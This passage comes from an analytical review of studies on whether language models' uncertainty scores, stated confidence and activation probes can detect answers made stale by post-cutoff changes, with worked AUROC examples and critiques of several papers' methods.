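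One study's main evidence concerns accuracy rather than confidence. Researchers trained versions of T5, an older Google model, on news from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on all nine years without dates, and nine others were each trained on a single year. The undated version was more accurate on facts that stayed true for a long time, while the single-year versions were more accurate on facts that lasted less than five years. When asked who headed New York City's government in 2016, the undated version named Michael Bloomberg, who had left office at the end of 2013.

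Dhingra and colleagues also wrote 86 questions about future years, such as where the NBA All-Star Game would take place in 2022, and measured the entropy of the models' predictions. For models trained evenly on all nine years of news, entropy rose as the year in the question got later, and it was highest for facts that change often. But a T5 model without the news training had low entropy for every type of question and every year, and the researchers write that it "remains confidently incorrect". None of the models predicted the changes that came after training. The set of questions is small, and the researchers acknowledge that the entropies partly reflect how many answers are plausible.

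In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) measured confidence as the probability of the first token, using about 47,000 queries from Wikidata. They compared mutable facts, such as a player's current team, with two kinds of immutable fact: those with one correct answer, like a capital city, and those with several, like a country's neighbours. Including the second kind helps separate the effect of change from the effect of having more than one possible answer.

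| Mean confidence | Immutable, one answer | Immutable, several answers | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca (tuned LLaMA) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Falcon | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Every model was least confident about mutable facts. Much of the drop in confidence from single-answer facts also appears for immutable facts with several answers, so change explains only part of it. The models were also much less accurate on mutable facts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from competing answers and how much from poorly learned facts.

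Llama-2-Chat is the model in the table most like a commercial assistant, because Meta tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its gap between single-answer and mutable facts is 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the base model, which is consistent with the concern about lost runner-up answers. Alpaca and Falcon-Instruct, tuned on example answers, have slightly larger gaps than their base models. Three tuned models are too few to establish a pattern.

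*DYNAMICQA* gives less support to the averaging effect. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) counted how often Wikidata editors had changed the answer to a question, and compared about 2,500 facts with no edits to about 2,500 with more than one. They calculated semantic entropy from the likelihoods of whole answers, so their values are much higher than those from the count-based formula, which can't exceed 2.30 for ten samples.

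| Mean semantic entropy | No edits | More than one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The differences are small, and for Llama-2-Chat the edited facts have the lower entropy. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy doesn't indicate how changeable a fact is.

This doesn't refute averaging, though. Without supporting documents, the models answered only 7 to 13 percent of these questions correctly, so they were mostly guessing, and guessing produces high entropy whether or not the fact changes. An edit to the database can also correct a mistake rather than record a change in the world.

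The number of edits did predict how models responded to new information. When the researchers supplied a text containing a substituted answer, Llama-2-Chat adopted that answer for 78 percent of the unedited facts but only 61 percent of the edited ones. By contrast, Fierro and colleagues had found that most of their models replaced mutable facts more readily. Marjanović and colleagues suspect that the results conflict because the studies selected facts differently.

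All these measurements come from models released between 2019 and 2024, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current ones. Elbadry and colleagues provide more recent and more direct evidence, having measured entropy on stale answers themselves.

### A kind of fact, not a date

If averaging works as described, answers with low confidence expire more often than answers with high confidence. In an invented set of 1,000 answers, all correct at release, 800 concern stable facts and have a confidence of 0.95, while 200 concern changeable facts and have a confidence of 0.40. Two years later, 40 answers in the first group (5 percent) and 80 in the second (40 percent) have expired. Low confidence then separates expired answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.77, close to the average that Farquhar and colleagues report for semantic entropy on wrong answers in general.

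But these 200 answers had the same low confidence on release day. As with the club that replaces its coach every year, low confidence indicates only that a fact is of a kind that changes often, not when it changes. It also doesn't help identify the 40 stale answers in the confident group.

The hardest case should be a fact that changes for the first time after a long stable period. Elizabeth II was Queen of the United Kingdom from 1952 until September 2022. If a model's training text ends a few months before then, seventy years of writing name her as the monarch, and no competing answer lowers the model's confidence. This is an inference from how averaging works, since none of the experiments above isolated first changes.

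A model might still be somewhat less confident about such facts if it has learned that monarchs, unlike birthplaces, eventually change. Fierro and colleagues found some support for this kind of generalisation. They trained a probe to tell mutable from immutable facts, and it typically classified about 85 percent of facts correctly, even for types of relation absent from its training. But a model can represent this distinction in its activations without becoming much less confident about mutable facts, as the small gap for Llama-2-Chat suggests.

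## How well do uncertainty scores separate stale answers from correct ones?

Uncertainty scores probably do better than chance at separating stale answers from correct ones, but not well enough for an operator to rely on them. The most direct evidence comes from Elbadry and colleagues, who report that such scores barely beat chance. However, they compared facts that had changed with facts that hadn't, and most of the answers in both groups were probably wrong. Their entropy figures, which come closer to comparing stale answers with correct ones, show a modest difference.

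### The questions and the answer categories

The dataset has 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Each question names a year from 2010 to 2026, as in "Who coaches PSG in 2026?" Elbadry and colleagues left out mid-year handovers, where one year can have two correct answers.

The six models have between 2 and 9 billion weights, small by current standards. Their training cutoffs range from September 2022 for Llama-2 to June 2024 for Qwen-2.5 and two versions of Gemma-2. Each model gave one short answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token. It also gave ten randomly sampled answers, which were used to calculate semantic entropy. Elbadry and colleagues checked the short answer against their Wikidata list, accepting aliases and surnames alone. A fact counts as changed if the correct holder for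 the year in the question took over after the model's cutoff.

Elbadry and colleagues analyse five categories of answer. They use a sixth category, stable confabulation, only to balance the classifiers' training data. The counts below are totals across all six models.

| Category | Fact since the cutoff | Whom the model names | Answers | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable correct | Unchanged | The correct holder | 2,615 | 1.12 |
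| Anachronism | Unchanged | Someone who left before the cutoff | 1,903 | Not reported |
| Stable confabulation | Unchanged | Another wrong answer | 12,473 | Not reported |
| Stale recall | Changed | Someone who left before the cutoff | 454 | 1.99 |
| Obsolete current | Changed | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | 396 | Not reported |
| Confabulation | Changed | Nobody on the list | 2,139 | 2.93 |

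The other 1,086 answers fall outside these categories.

A stale answer counts as stale recall if it had already expired by the model's training cutoff, and as obsolete current if it expired later. Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. This is stale recall, because the club had dismissed him in December 2020, before the cutoff. Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania at the cutoff, so naming him for 2024 is obsolete current.

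An anachronism is an outdated answer, like stale recall, but about a fact that hasn't changed since the cutoff. For example, Llama-2 named Toshiba as the 2020 owner of the computer maker Dynabook, although Sharp owned it by then.

### What the near-chance scores compare

Elbadry and colleagues tested eight scores that need only the model's answers and token probabilities. They used only questions about years after each model's cutoff and measured how well each score ranked changed facts above unchanged ones. The average AUROC over the six models was 0.53 for token entropy and 0.54 for semantic entropy. The margin between the most likely tokens had the lowest, 0.49. Answer length, which hardly measures uncertainty, reached 0.54. A probe they trained to recognise changed facts from the model's activations reached 0.89.

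This test counts every answer about a changed fact as a positive case and every answer about an unchanged fact as a negative one, whatever the model said. Only 15 percent of the categorised answers about unchanged facts were correct, ranging from 8 percent for Qwen-2.5 to 24 percent for the larger Gemma model. Among the answers about changed facts, 28 percent were stale and the rest were confabulations. The test therefore mostly compares wrong guesses with other wrong guesses. Outdated answers also appear in both groups, because anachronisms count as negative cases.

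An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a score is perfect at telling the kinds of answer apart and gives every correct answer a low value, every outdated answer a medium value and every confabulation a high value. Take 100 answers about changed facts, of which 30 are outdated and 70 are confabulations, and 100 answers about unchanged facts, of which 15 are correct, 10 are outdated and 75 are confabulations. This is roughly the mix in the table. The AUROC counts the pairs in which the answer about the changed fact has the higher score, with ties counting half:

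30 × (15 + ½ · 10) + 70 × (15 + 10 + ½ · 75) = 600 + 4,375 = 4,975

That is 4,975 of 10,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.50. The same score would have an AUROC of 1 if the test compared stale answers with correct ones. A near-chance result on changed versus unchanged facts can therefore occur whether the score separates stale answers from correct ones perfectly, partly or not at all. The table's counts cover all years, and Elbadry and colleagues don't break down the later years they used for the test, so the mix in the test may differ.

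The result shows that low confidence is a poor guide to which facts have changed, at least when the model knows little about the subject. An operator couldn't use average entropy to decide which of these posts to look up again. The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. For Qwen-2.5, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 ± 0.12, so there could be a weak signal in either direction.

### Entropy is higher for stale recall than for correct answers

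The average entropies support a different conclusion from the AUROCs. Stale recall averages 1.99, about halfway between correct answers (1.12) and confabulations (2.93), so entropy is at least somewhat sensitive to this kind of stale answer. If Elbadry and colleagues used natural logarithms, the average for correct answers is equivalent to an even choice among three tokens (e^1.12 ≈ 3.1), compared with about seven for stale recall and almost nineteen for confabulation.

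Elbadry and colleagues nevertheless emphasise how many stale recalls an entropy screen misses. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, the screen missed 55 percent of them, and 31 percent had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Both numbers should be compared with what a useless score would produce. Such a score would place about 50 percent of stale recalls below the median correct answer, since half of all correct answers fall there by definition.

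Elbadry and colleagues don't state which answers' entropies define the 80th percentile, and the baseline for the 55 percent depends on this. The most natural reading is that they used correct answers, so the screen wrongly flags 20 percent of those. If they used all answers, the threshold would be higher, because most answers were poor guesses, and the screen would probably flag far fewer correct ones. Under either reading, a score that couldn't distinguish stale recalls from the answers used to set the threshold would miss about 80 percent of the stale recalls.

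The paper's appendix also states, confusingly, that setting the threshold at a lower percentile makes the screen miss more stale answers. If the screen flags scores above the threshold, lowering the threshold cannot make it miss more.

Under the natural reading, these figures give a rough estimate of the missing AUROC for stale answers against correct ones. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of stale answers caught against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged. The figures supply two points on that curve, since flagging 20 percent of correct answers catches 45 percent of stale ones, and flagging 50 percent catches 69 percent. Joining these points to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.64, ranging from 0.58 for Qwen-2.5 to 0.69 for Llama-3.1. The first point, at the 80th percentile, is uncertain, and without it the estimate falls to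 about 0.60. Both estimates are well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues report for wrong answers in general.

An AUROC of 0.64 is of little use in practice. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 correct and 100 stale. The screen flags 180 of the correct answers and 45 of the stale ones. A reviewer who checks all 225 flagged answers finds that one in five is stale, compared with one in ten when picking at random. The other 55 stale answers reach users unchecked.

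Some of these figures rest on very few answers. Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 stale recalls, so its miss rate of 72 percent represents 13 missed answers, and two more or fewer would change the rate by 11 percentage points. Elbadry and colleagues also report that 35.2 percent of Qwen-2.5's stale recalls were more confident than its median correct answer, but no whole number out of 18 comes to 35.2 percent, so that figure must be based on a different set of answers or be an error. The overall miss rate is more reliable. The six-model average gives Qwen-2.5's 18 answers the same weight as Llama-2's 190, but weighting each model by its number of stale recalls still gives about 54 percent.

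Elbadry and colleagues' explanation for why semantic entropy fails also doesn't fit their averages well. They describe stale recalls as perfectly self-consistent, meaning the model gives the same outdated name in every sample. But a token entropy of 1.99 suggests that the samples often start differently. Some of that variation may come from different wordings of the same name. The semantic entropy for each category would settle the matter, but they report only the AUROC.

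### The ordinary stale answer

The 1.99 figure is little evidence about answers like "Wolf", because Elbadry and colleagues report no entropy for obsolete current answers. There is reason to expect a lower value for them. By September 2022, Llama-2's training text could already include articles naming Tuchel's successors at PSG, so several names were plausible answers. That text could not name Shapiro as the sitting governor, so Wolf's name was as well supported at the cutoff as that of any governor who is still in office today.

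Stale answers could still have higher entropy than correct ones, because posts that changed hands after the cutoff tend to be posts that change hands often, such as head coach at a club that replaces its coach every year. Answers about these posts probably have higher entropy even when they are correct. The difference would then reflect how often the post changes hands rather than whether the answer is out of date.

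The same problem affects the comparison between 1.12 and 1.99. Elbadry and colleagues don't break the entropies down by kind of fact, so the stale recalls may include more football coaches than the correct answers do. The questions may also differ in the year they ask about. Their example of a stable correct answer is Mark Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014, while a question about a changed fact must concern a year after the cutoff. Dhingra and colleagues found that entropy can rise with the year in the question, which may explain some of the difference. The entropy gap might shrink if the two groups were matched on kind of fact and year.

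The 1.99 figure is more relevant to answers that were outdated before release, such as the old medical verdicts that Vladika and colleagues studied.

Questions from real users also differ from these because they often leave out the year. Including "2026" in a question may make a model less certain because the date is later than its training text, but "Who coaches PSG?" contains no such cue.

### Confidence and changeable questions

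If entropy mainly reflects the kind of fact, it should at least tell changeable questions from stable ones. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* with EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from users of a chat assistant. Trained linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same over time and "mutable" if it changes. As a rule of thumb, facts that had held for 20 to 30 years counted as established.

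The confidence test measured mean token entropy and perplexity on 200 questions of each type for eleven open models. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens it produces. The correlation between score and label ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 across the models. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to AUROCs between about 0.60 and 0.70. In a regression, a single score did little to predict the label. McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the score adds nothing and 1 when it predicts perfectly, was at most 0.07 for ten of the models and 0.137 for the other.

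There is little evidence that correlations are stronger in larger models, although Pletenev and colleagues see a slight trend in that direction. In LLaMA 3.1, the correlation with entropy was lower for the 70-billion-parameter version (0.21) than for the 8-billion version (0.33).

The larger LLaMA model did much better when the researchers asked it to classify the questions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, was 0.875 out of 1. Random guessing would score 0.637, and a small classifier trained for the task scored 0.906. A model can therefore recognise that a question has a changeable answer without being much less confident when it answers.

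On the same 400 questions, GPT-4o's decisions to search the web also correlated more strongly with whether the question was mutable (at least 0.66) than with any of the uncertainty scores (at most 0.36).

In a separate test, Pletenev and colleagues used five uncertainty scores to predict whether the smaller LLaMA 3.1 model had correctly answered questions from six older datasets. The AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. The classifier's estimate of whether a question was evergreen did no better than chance on its own, at 0.47 to 0.52, but adding it to an uncertainty score sometimes helped. It raised the AUROC of mean token entropy from 0.56 to 0.70 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but lowered that of maximum token entropy from 0.61 to 0.56 on Natural Questions, which consists of search queries. At most 18 percent of the questions in any of these datasets were mutable, so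 the test doesn't show how well the combination would work on mostly mutable questions.

Some of these datasets' answer keys have also gone stale, a problem that affects research on uncertainty scores more widely. TriviaQA, released in 2017, lists Princess Beatrice as fifth in line to the British throne, but by 2025 the correct answer was Prince Harry. A model that still names Beatrice is marked correct, and if it does so confidently, the evaluation credits the uncertainty score for treating the stale answer as reliable. A good AUROC on an old answer key is therefore weak evidence that a score can detect stale answers.

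### Asking the model how sure it is

An operator without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence, but stated confidence can be badly misleading even for invented answers, which token entropy detects fairly well. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, compared the two on questions that included plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Token entropy separated good answers from fabrications with an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 across four model families, because the models tended to state higher confidence in their fabrications. An operator could in principle reverse the stated-confidence score, but this would work only if the models showed the same tendency on the questions users ask.

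Stale answers also raise the question of whether a model recognises where its own knowledge ends. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, all monthly figures such as inflation, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one prompt, the model had to pick the correct value from a short list. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess, so the model's choice also showed whether it claimed to know the answer.

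The researchers then compared when each model's knowledge ends with when its claims of knowledge end. They defined the end of knowledge as the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance, which is about 27 percent. They defined the end of claims as the last quarter in which the model claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015–2020. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims continued until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. A different threshold still gave a gap of six to seven quarters.

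The seven-quarter figure may overstate the problem for other subjects. The developer gives December 2023 as the model's cutoff, so the training text probably covered 2022. Exact monthly figures are hard to memorise, and perhaps the model could answer many other questions about that year correctly. For the economic series, its responses marked 53 percent of the values as known, but it gave the right value for only 32 percent, so those responses weren't a good guide to its accuracy on these figures.

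GPT-5 did much better at its cutoff. Its knowledge and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff, and it disclaimed knowledge of all 231 later facts in the controlled set. But it also disclaimed knowledge of 46 percent of the earlier facts and still answered 75 percent of those correctly. An alarm based on these disclaimers would flag the questions beyond the cutoff, but also many that the model can answer. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date also cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy hardly changed.

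Even GPT-5's good result may not carry over to stale answers. Every question in the test names a month, so a model can decline simply because the date is too recent. A question about inflation in June 2023 also has no earlier correct answer for the model to repeat. "Who governs Pennsylvania?" names no date, and the model can answer with the name of a former governor.

Wu, Lu and colleagues also asked models about events after the cutoff, in this case scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, all six models were close to chance and overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 16 to 31 percentage points. When the models had to choose which of four approaches would succeed, the gap was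 only 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at least 20 for the other four. How well a model is calibrated about events after its cutoff can therefore depend on the question format.

The cutoff made little difference to accuracy. In the four models with events on both sides of it, accuracy after the cutoff ranged from 1 point lower to 5 points higher on yes-or-no questions, and was 3 to 6 points lower on multiple-choice questions. Wu and colleagues don't split their main calibration results at the cutoff, so it's unclear whether confidence fell too. Their questions also cover new results, not facts that replaced older ones.

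*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 newer models in August 2026, without web search. A quarter of the 3,000 questions concerned events after the cutoff, and the rest concerned invented things, obscure facts and values deleted from a document. Claude 5 Sonnet declined or hedged on 74 percent of all questions, and when it gave a plain answer, its stated confidence was off by 14 points on average. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on 28 percent and was off by 37 points. Gemma 4 31B declined or hedged on 57 percent but was off by 74 points.

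Half the questions had no correct answer a model could give, so a large gap mostly means high confidence in false statements. On the questions about later events, only 4.8 percent of responses were correct and unqualified. The scoring labels don't distinguish a wrong answer that used to be right from one the model made up.

Şenol and colleagues also found a problem with logging stated confidence. Their prompt told models to report a confidence of 0 if they hadn't given an answer, but they did so for only 7 to 80 percent of refusals, depending on the model. Some models reported values such as 0.95, perhaps because the number reflected confidence in the decision to decline. A dashboard that averages these numbers could therefore show rising confidence when a model starts to refuse more questions.

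### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a 2026 frontier model's confidence in ordinary stale answers with its confidence in matching correct ones. Elbadry and colleagues isolate outdated answers, but only in models with up to 9 billion parameters, and they leave open whether their findings hold at frontier scale. The studies of newer models measure confidence on questions about events after the training cutoff, but they don't separate outdated answers from guesses.

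A direct test would pair posts whose holder changed after the cutoff with posts whose holder didn't. The posts in each pair would need to match in type, how often the holder had changed before, how much text about them the model had probably seen, and the year in the question. Otherwise, any of these factors, rather than a stale answer, could explain a difference in entropy.

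## Can the model's internal states reveal that a fact has expired?

A model's internal states can help estimate which facts have probably expired, but they can't show that a particular fact has changed. The best probe so far, built by Elbadry and colleagues, separates changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. They conclude that a model encodes whether a fact has changed since training, independently of correctness and uncertainty. Their tests don't rule out a simpler explanation, in which the probe combines the kind of fact with the time between the training cutoff and the year in the question.

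### How the drift probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of several thousand activations for every token. Elbadry and colleagues take the vector h at the first token of the model's answer and train a linear probe on it:

P(changed) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the output is high for questions about changed facts and low for the others. The researchers repeat this for every layer and report the best one. Picking the best of about 30 or 40 layers could inflate the reported score, but the effect is small because the scores of each model's top five layers differ by at most 0.007.

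The training labels come from Wikidata and record whether a fact has changed since the cutoff, regardless of what the model answers. The probe needs these labels only during training.

Two precautions make the test harder. All questions about a given fact go into either the training set or the test set, so the probe can't succeed by memorising that a particular club changed its coach. As in the test of the confidence scores, the questions cover only years after the cutoff. Without this restriction, a probe could do well from the year alone, because a question about 2015 can't involve a change made after 2022. This restriction lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average.

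It doesn't fully remove the influence of the year. Llama-2's test questions still range from soon after its 2022 cutoff to 2026, and a post is more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2024. The AUROC is highest for Llama-2 (0.95), which has the longest window, and lowest for the three models with cutoffs in June 2024 (0.83 to 0.85). This pattern would be expected if the year helped, although the later models also had fewer changed facts to learn from.

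On the same test, three existing methods that use internal states, none of them trained on drift labels, did little better than chance. A classifier trained to recognise true statements averaged 0.53, a method that looks for internally consistent answers 0.54, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy 0.57. When Elbadry and colleagues trained the first classifier on drift labels, it reached 0.82, so most of the gap comes from what a probe is trained to predict.

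The comparison lacks a classifier that receives only the kind of post and the year in the question. Such a classifier could do surprisingly well. Suppose half the questions concern posts of which 90 percent have changed hands, and half concern posts of which 10 percent have. A score that recognises only the kind of post then has an AUROC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

It would reach that value without any information about individual posts. Splitting the data by fact wouldn't lower it, because new facts would involve the same kinds of post. The four real kinds probably differ less than this, so the drift probe presumably uses other information too, perhaps including how long the last known holder had already served.

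### Do the independence tests show a separate signal?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that methods based on correctness or uncertainty cannot detect drift "by construction". To support this, they train two more probes on the same activations, one for whether the answer is correct and one for the model's uncertainty, and check whether the drift probe overlaps with either. The uncertainty probe predicts the part of the entropy that correctness doesn't explain, which is not exactly the entropy a dashboard would plot.

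They first measure the cosine between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. No cosine exceeds 0.136 in absolute value, and the median cosine between the drift and uncertainty probes is 0.019. But small cosines are normal in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in absolute value, which is 0.016 for Llama-2's 4,096 activations.

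A cosine near zero also doesn't show that two probes use different information. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe has weights (1, 0) on them while the other has weights (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is 0, but their scores are always identical.

Correctness probes trained on different questions can also be nearly perpendicular to each other. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computed a direction for correct answers for each of three question sets, covering science reasoning, school biology and popular misconceptions. In five models, most cosines between these directions were below 0.17 in absolute value, and none exceeded 0.31. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found nearly perpendicular probes for different tasks. It therefore isn't remarkable for a drift probe to be perpendicular to a correctness probe.

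The next test removes the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and trains a new drift probe on what remains. If W holds the two directions as columns, the remaining vector is

h⊥ = h − W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh

The new probe's AUROC differed from the old one's by at most 0.001. In the example with the duplicated activation, this test would also indicate independence, because removing the second copy leaves the first intact. An iterative version repeated the removal ten times, training a new correctness or uncertainty probe each time, and the drift probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.012. This is stronger evidence, but if a model spreads the same information widely across thousands of directions, removing ten could leave much of it in place.

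The correctness and uncertainty probes are a useful control because their scores are clearly related, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.40. Yet their weight vectors are also nearly perpendicular, and removing the other probes' directions changed neither probe's AUROC by more than 0.008. Only iterative removal detected the relation, and only in three of the six models. Passing the first two tests therefore doesn't establish independence.

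Comparing the scores directly is more informative, since the duplicated activation would give a correlation of 1. Drift scores had correlations of −0.02 to −0.12 with correctness scores and up to 0.20 in absolute value with uncertainty scores, so the drift probe isn't just measuring uncertainty. But the correlation with correctness would be weak in this dataset even if both probes were perfect. If there are equally many answers about changed and unchanged facts, and 15 percent of those about unchanged facts are correct but none of those about changed facts are, perfect scores would have a correlation of only −0.28.

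The last test uses no trained probe. It subtracts the average activation for unchanged facts from the average for changed facts, then compares the resulting drift direction with directions computed the same way for correctness and uncertainty. The cosine between drift and uncertainty ranges from 0.09 for Mistral to 0.60 for Llama-2, and the cosine between drift and correctness ranges from −0.15 to −0.45. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this overlap to confounding features, such as unfamiliar names, that shift the averages but that a trained probe learns to ignore. They may well be right, but a cosine of 0.60 still means that changed facts differ from unchanged ones partly in the direction of higher uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that uncertainty measures are blind to drift by construction.

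One of the paper's own results also weakens the claim of structural blindness. In Mistral, the correctness score alone predicted whether a fact had changed with an AUROC of 0.71. The conditions were probably easier than in the main test, because the drift probe reached 0.99 instead of 0.93, but a structurally blind score would still have had an AUROC of 0.5.

### Identical prompts, different cutoffs

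Elbadry and colleagues gave the same prompts to pairs of models with different cutoffs, using facts that changed between the two cutoffs. For example, Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania after Llama-2's cutoff but before Qwen-2.5's. If the drift probes work as intended, "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" should get a high score in Llama-2 and a low one in Qwen-2.5. Across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 percent of comparisons. The later model's probe alone fired in at most 0.2 percent of cases. The result held even for Mistral and Llama-3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart.

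This rules out any explanation based on the question alone, such as the person's fame or the kind of post, because both models get the same question. However, each model has its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. A probe that merely compared the year in the prompt with the cutoff would also pass. For a question about 2024, Llama-2's probe would have the higher score, because 2024 is well after Llama-2's cutoff but in the same year as Qwen-2.5's. A question about 2026 is after both cutoffs, but further from Llama-2's.

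Models contain the information such a probe would need. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models prompts like "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the present and future became more likely was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. In one model, OLMo2-7B, they found that a single direction in the activations carried this distinction. Swapping the activations along that direction between two prompts changed the tense of the next word.

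Instructions had little effect on this internal boundary. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models stated the new year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the tense boundary moved to it in only 1.7 percent. A probe that relied on the boundary would keep comparing years with the training cutoff, even when the assistant's instructions include today's date. OLMo2-7B isn't among the six models with drift probes, so it remains untested whether those probes use such a direction.

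Comparing years can't be the whole explanation, because every question in the main test is about a year after the cutoff, so a before-or-after signal would be the same for all of them. A probe could still do well in both tests by combining the number of years since the cutoff with the kind of post. Ruling that out would require comparing posts of the same kind, in the same model and for the same year, where some had changed hands and others hadn't.

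The cross-cutoff percentages may also be too high. The comparison between Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 uses 985 questions, 28 percent of the dataset, but the test set contains only a fifth of the facts. Unless the researchers used additional splits that they don't describe, many of these questions must concern facts that at least one of the probes was trained on.

The cutoffs are uncertain as well. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cutoffs corresponding to different phases of training. Elbadry and colleagues place Mistral's cutoff in September 2023, the month the company released the model, so its training text must end somewhat earlier. Facts that changed between that earlier date and September 2023 would be labeled "unchanged" even though the training text doesn't include the change.

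Another experiment hints at what the activations represent. For heads of government, Elbadry and colleagues computed the average difference between activations for outdated and correct answers, then added it to the activations while the model was answering. The raw score of the outdated name fell in all five models, while that of the current holder stayed the same or rose. But in three models, the same addition also lowered the scores of correct names and raised those of past holders. They conclude that the direction encodes competition between holders "rather than staleness specifically". One would expect such competition for posts that have changed hands often, whether or not the latest holder is still in office.

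### Why no probe can register the change

The general limit on label-free monitors also applies to probes, because a model with fixed weights computes the same activations for the same prompt before and after a fact changes. Suppose a state's governor resigns on a Tuesday. The vector h for "Who governs this state in 2026?" is the same on Monday and Wednesday, and so is the probe's score, w · h + b, so a probe that classified the fact correctly on Monday is wrong on Wednesday.

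A probe can give the probability that a fact has expired. If clubs of a certain kind each have a 50 percent chance of replacing their coach in any year, then 75 percent of them will have a new coach two years after the cutoff. A good probe could assign 0.75 to all of them and be well calibrated, but the score wouldn't show which quarter still have the old coach. An operator could use such scores to decide which answers to look up first.

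Elbadry and colleagues claim in their related-work section that looking things up when the drift signal is high gives comparable accuracy with less retrieval. Neither the section they cite for this claim nor the rest of the paper reports such an experiment, so it is unknown how much this would reduce retrieval, if at all.

With an undated question such as "Who coaches PSG?", the activations carry no information about how much time has passed since the cutoff, so the probe would give the same score three years after release as one month after. An operator would have to supply the elapsed time separately. None of the drift-probe tests used undated questions.

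### When the model already holds the newer fact

The limit applies to changes that the model has never seen. If a fact changed before the cutoff, the weights may contain both the older and newer answers, and a probe could in principle detect that the model is about to give the wrong one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 of heads of state and government, company and organisation leaders, and coaches.

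A handover counts as a conflict if the model gives the older name a higher probability than the newer one on an undated question, such as "Who is the chairperson of this organisation?", but gives the newer name the higher probability when the question mentions a date in that person's term. To exclude cases where the model barely knows the newer name even with a date, the researchers require that name to have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, equivalent to a probability of about 5 percent. The share of handovers that passed this filter ranged from 28 percent for the smallest model to 66 percent for Llama-3.1, and 4 to 10 percent of those that passed were conflicts.

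A short date prefix before the question made the newer name more probable in 61 to 81 percent of the conflicts, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date answer did so in only 15 to 42 percent. The date prefix figures are less impressive than they look, because Hossain and colleagues had selected these conflicts on the basis that the models responded to a slightly differently worded date. The measure also compares only two names. When the models generated text freely, they often continued with a definition or something else that wasn't a name, and no method consistently produced the newer name.

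The date prefix left 93 to 98 percent of a matched set of non-conflict answers unchanged, so an operator might add a date to every question instead of trying to detect conflicts. But the researchers chose dates within the newer person's term, and an operator who doesn't know when the fact changed would have to use today's date, which may be well after the cutoff.

Detection was much less successful. Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the undated question. Its AUROC on new subjects ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The test set of 1,337 questions contained only 32 to 87 conflicts, depending on the model. With 32 conflicts, chance can move the AUROC by about 0.10 in either direction, so the lowest value is consistent with guessing. The values for Mistral (0.66) and Llama-3.1 (0.60) are probably better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. At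 the main threshold, the Mistral probe flagged 146 questions, of which 16 were conflicts, and missed 55 other conflicts.

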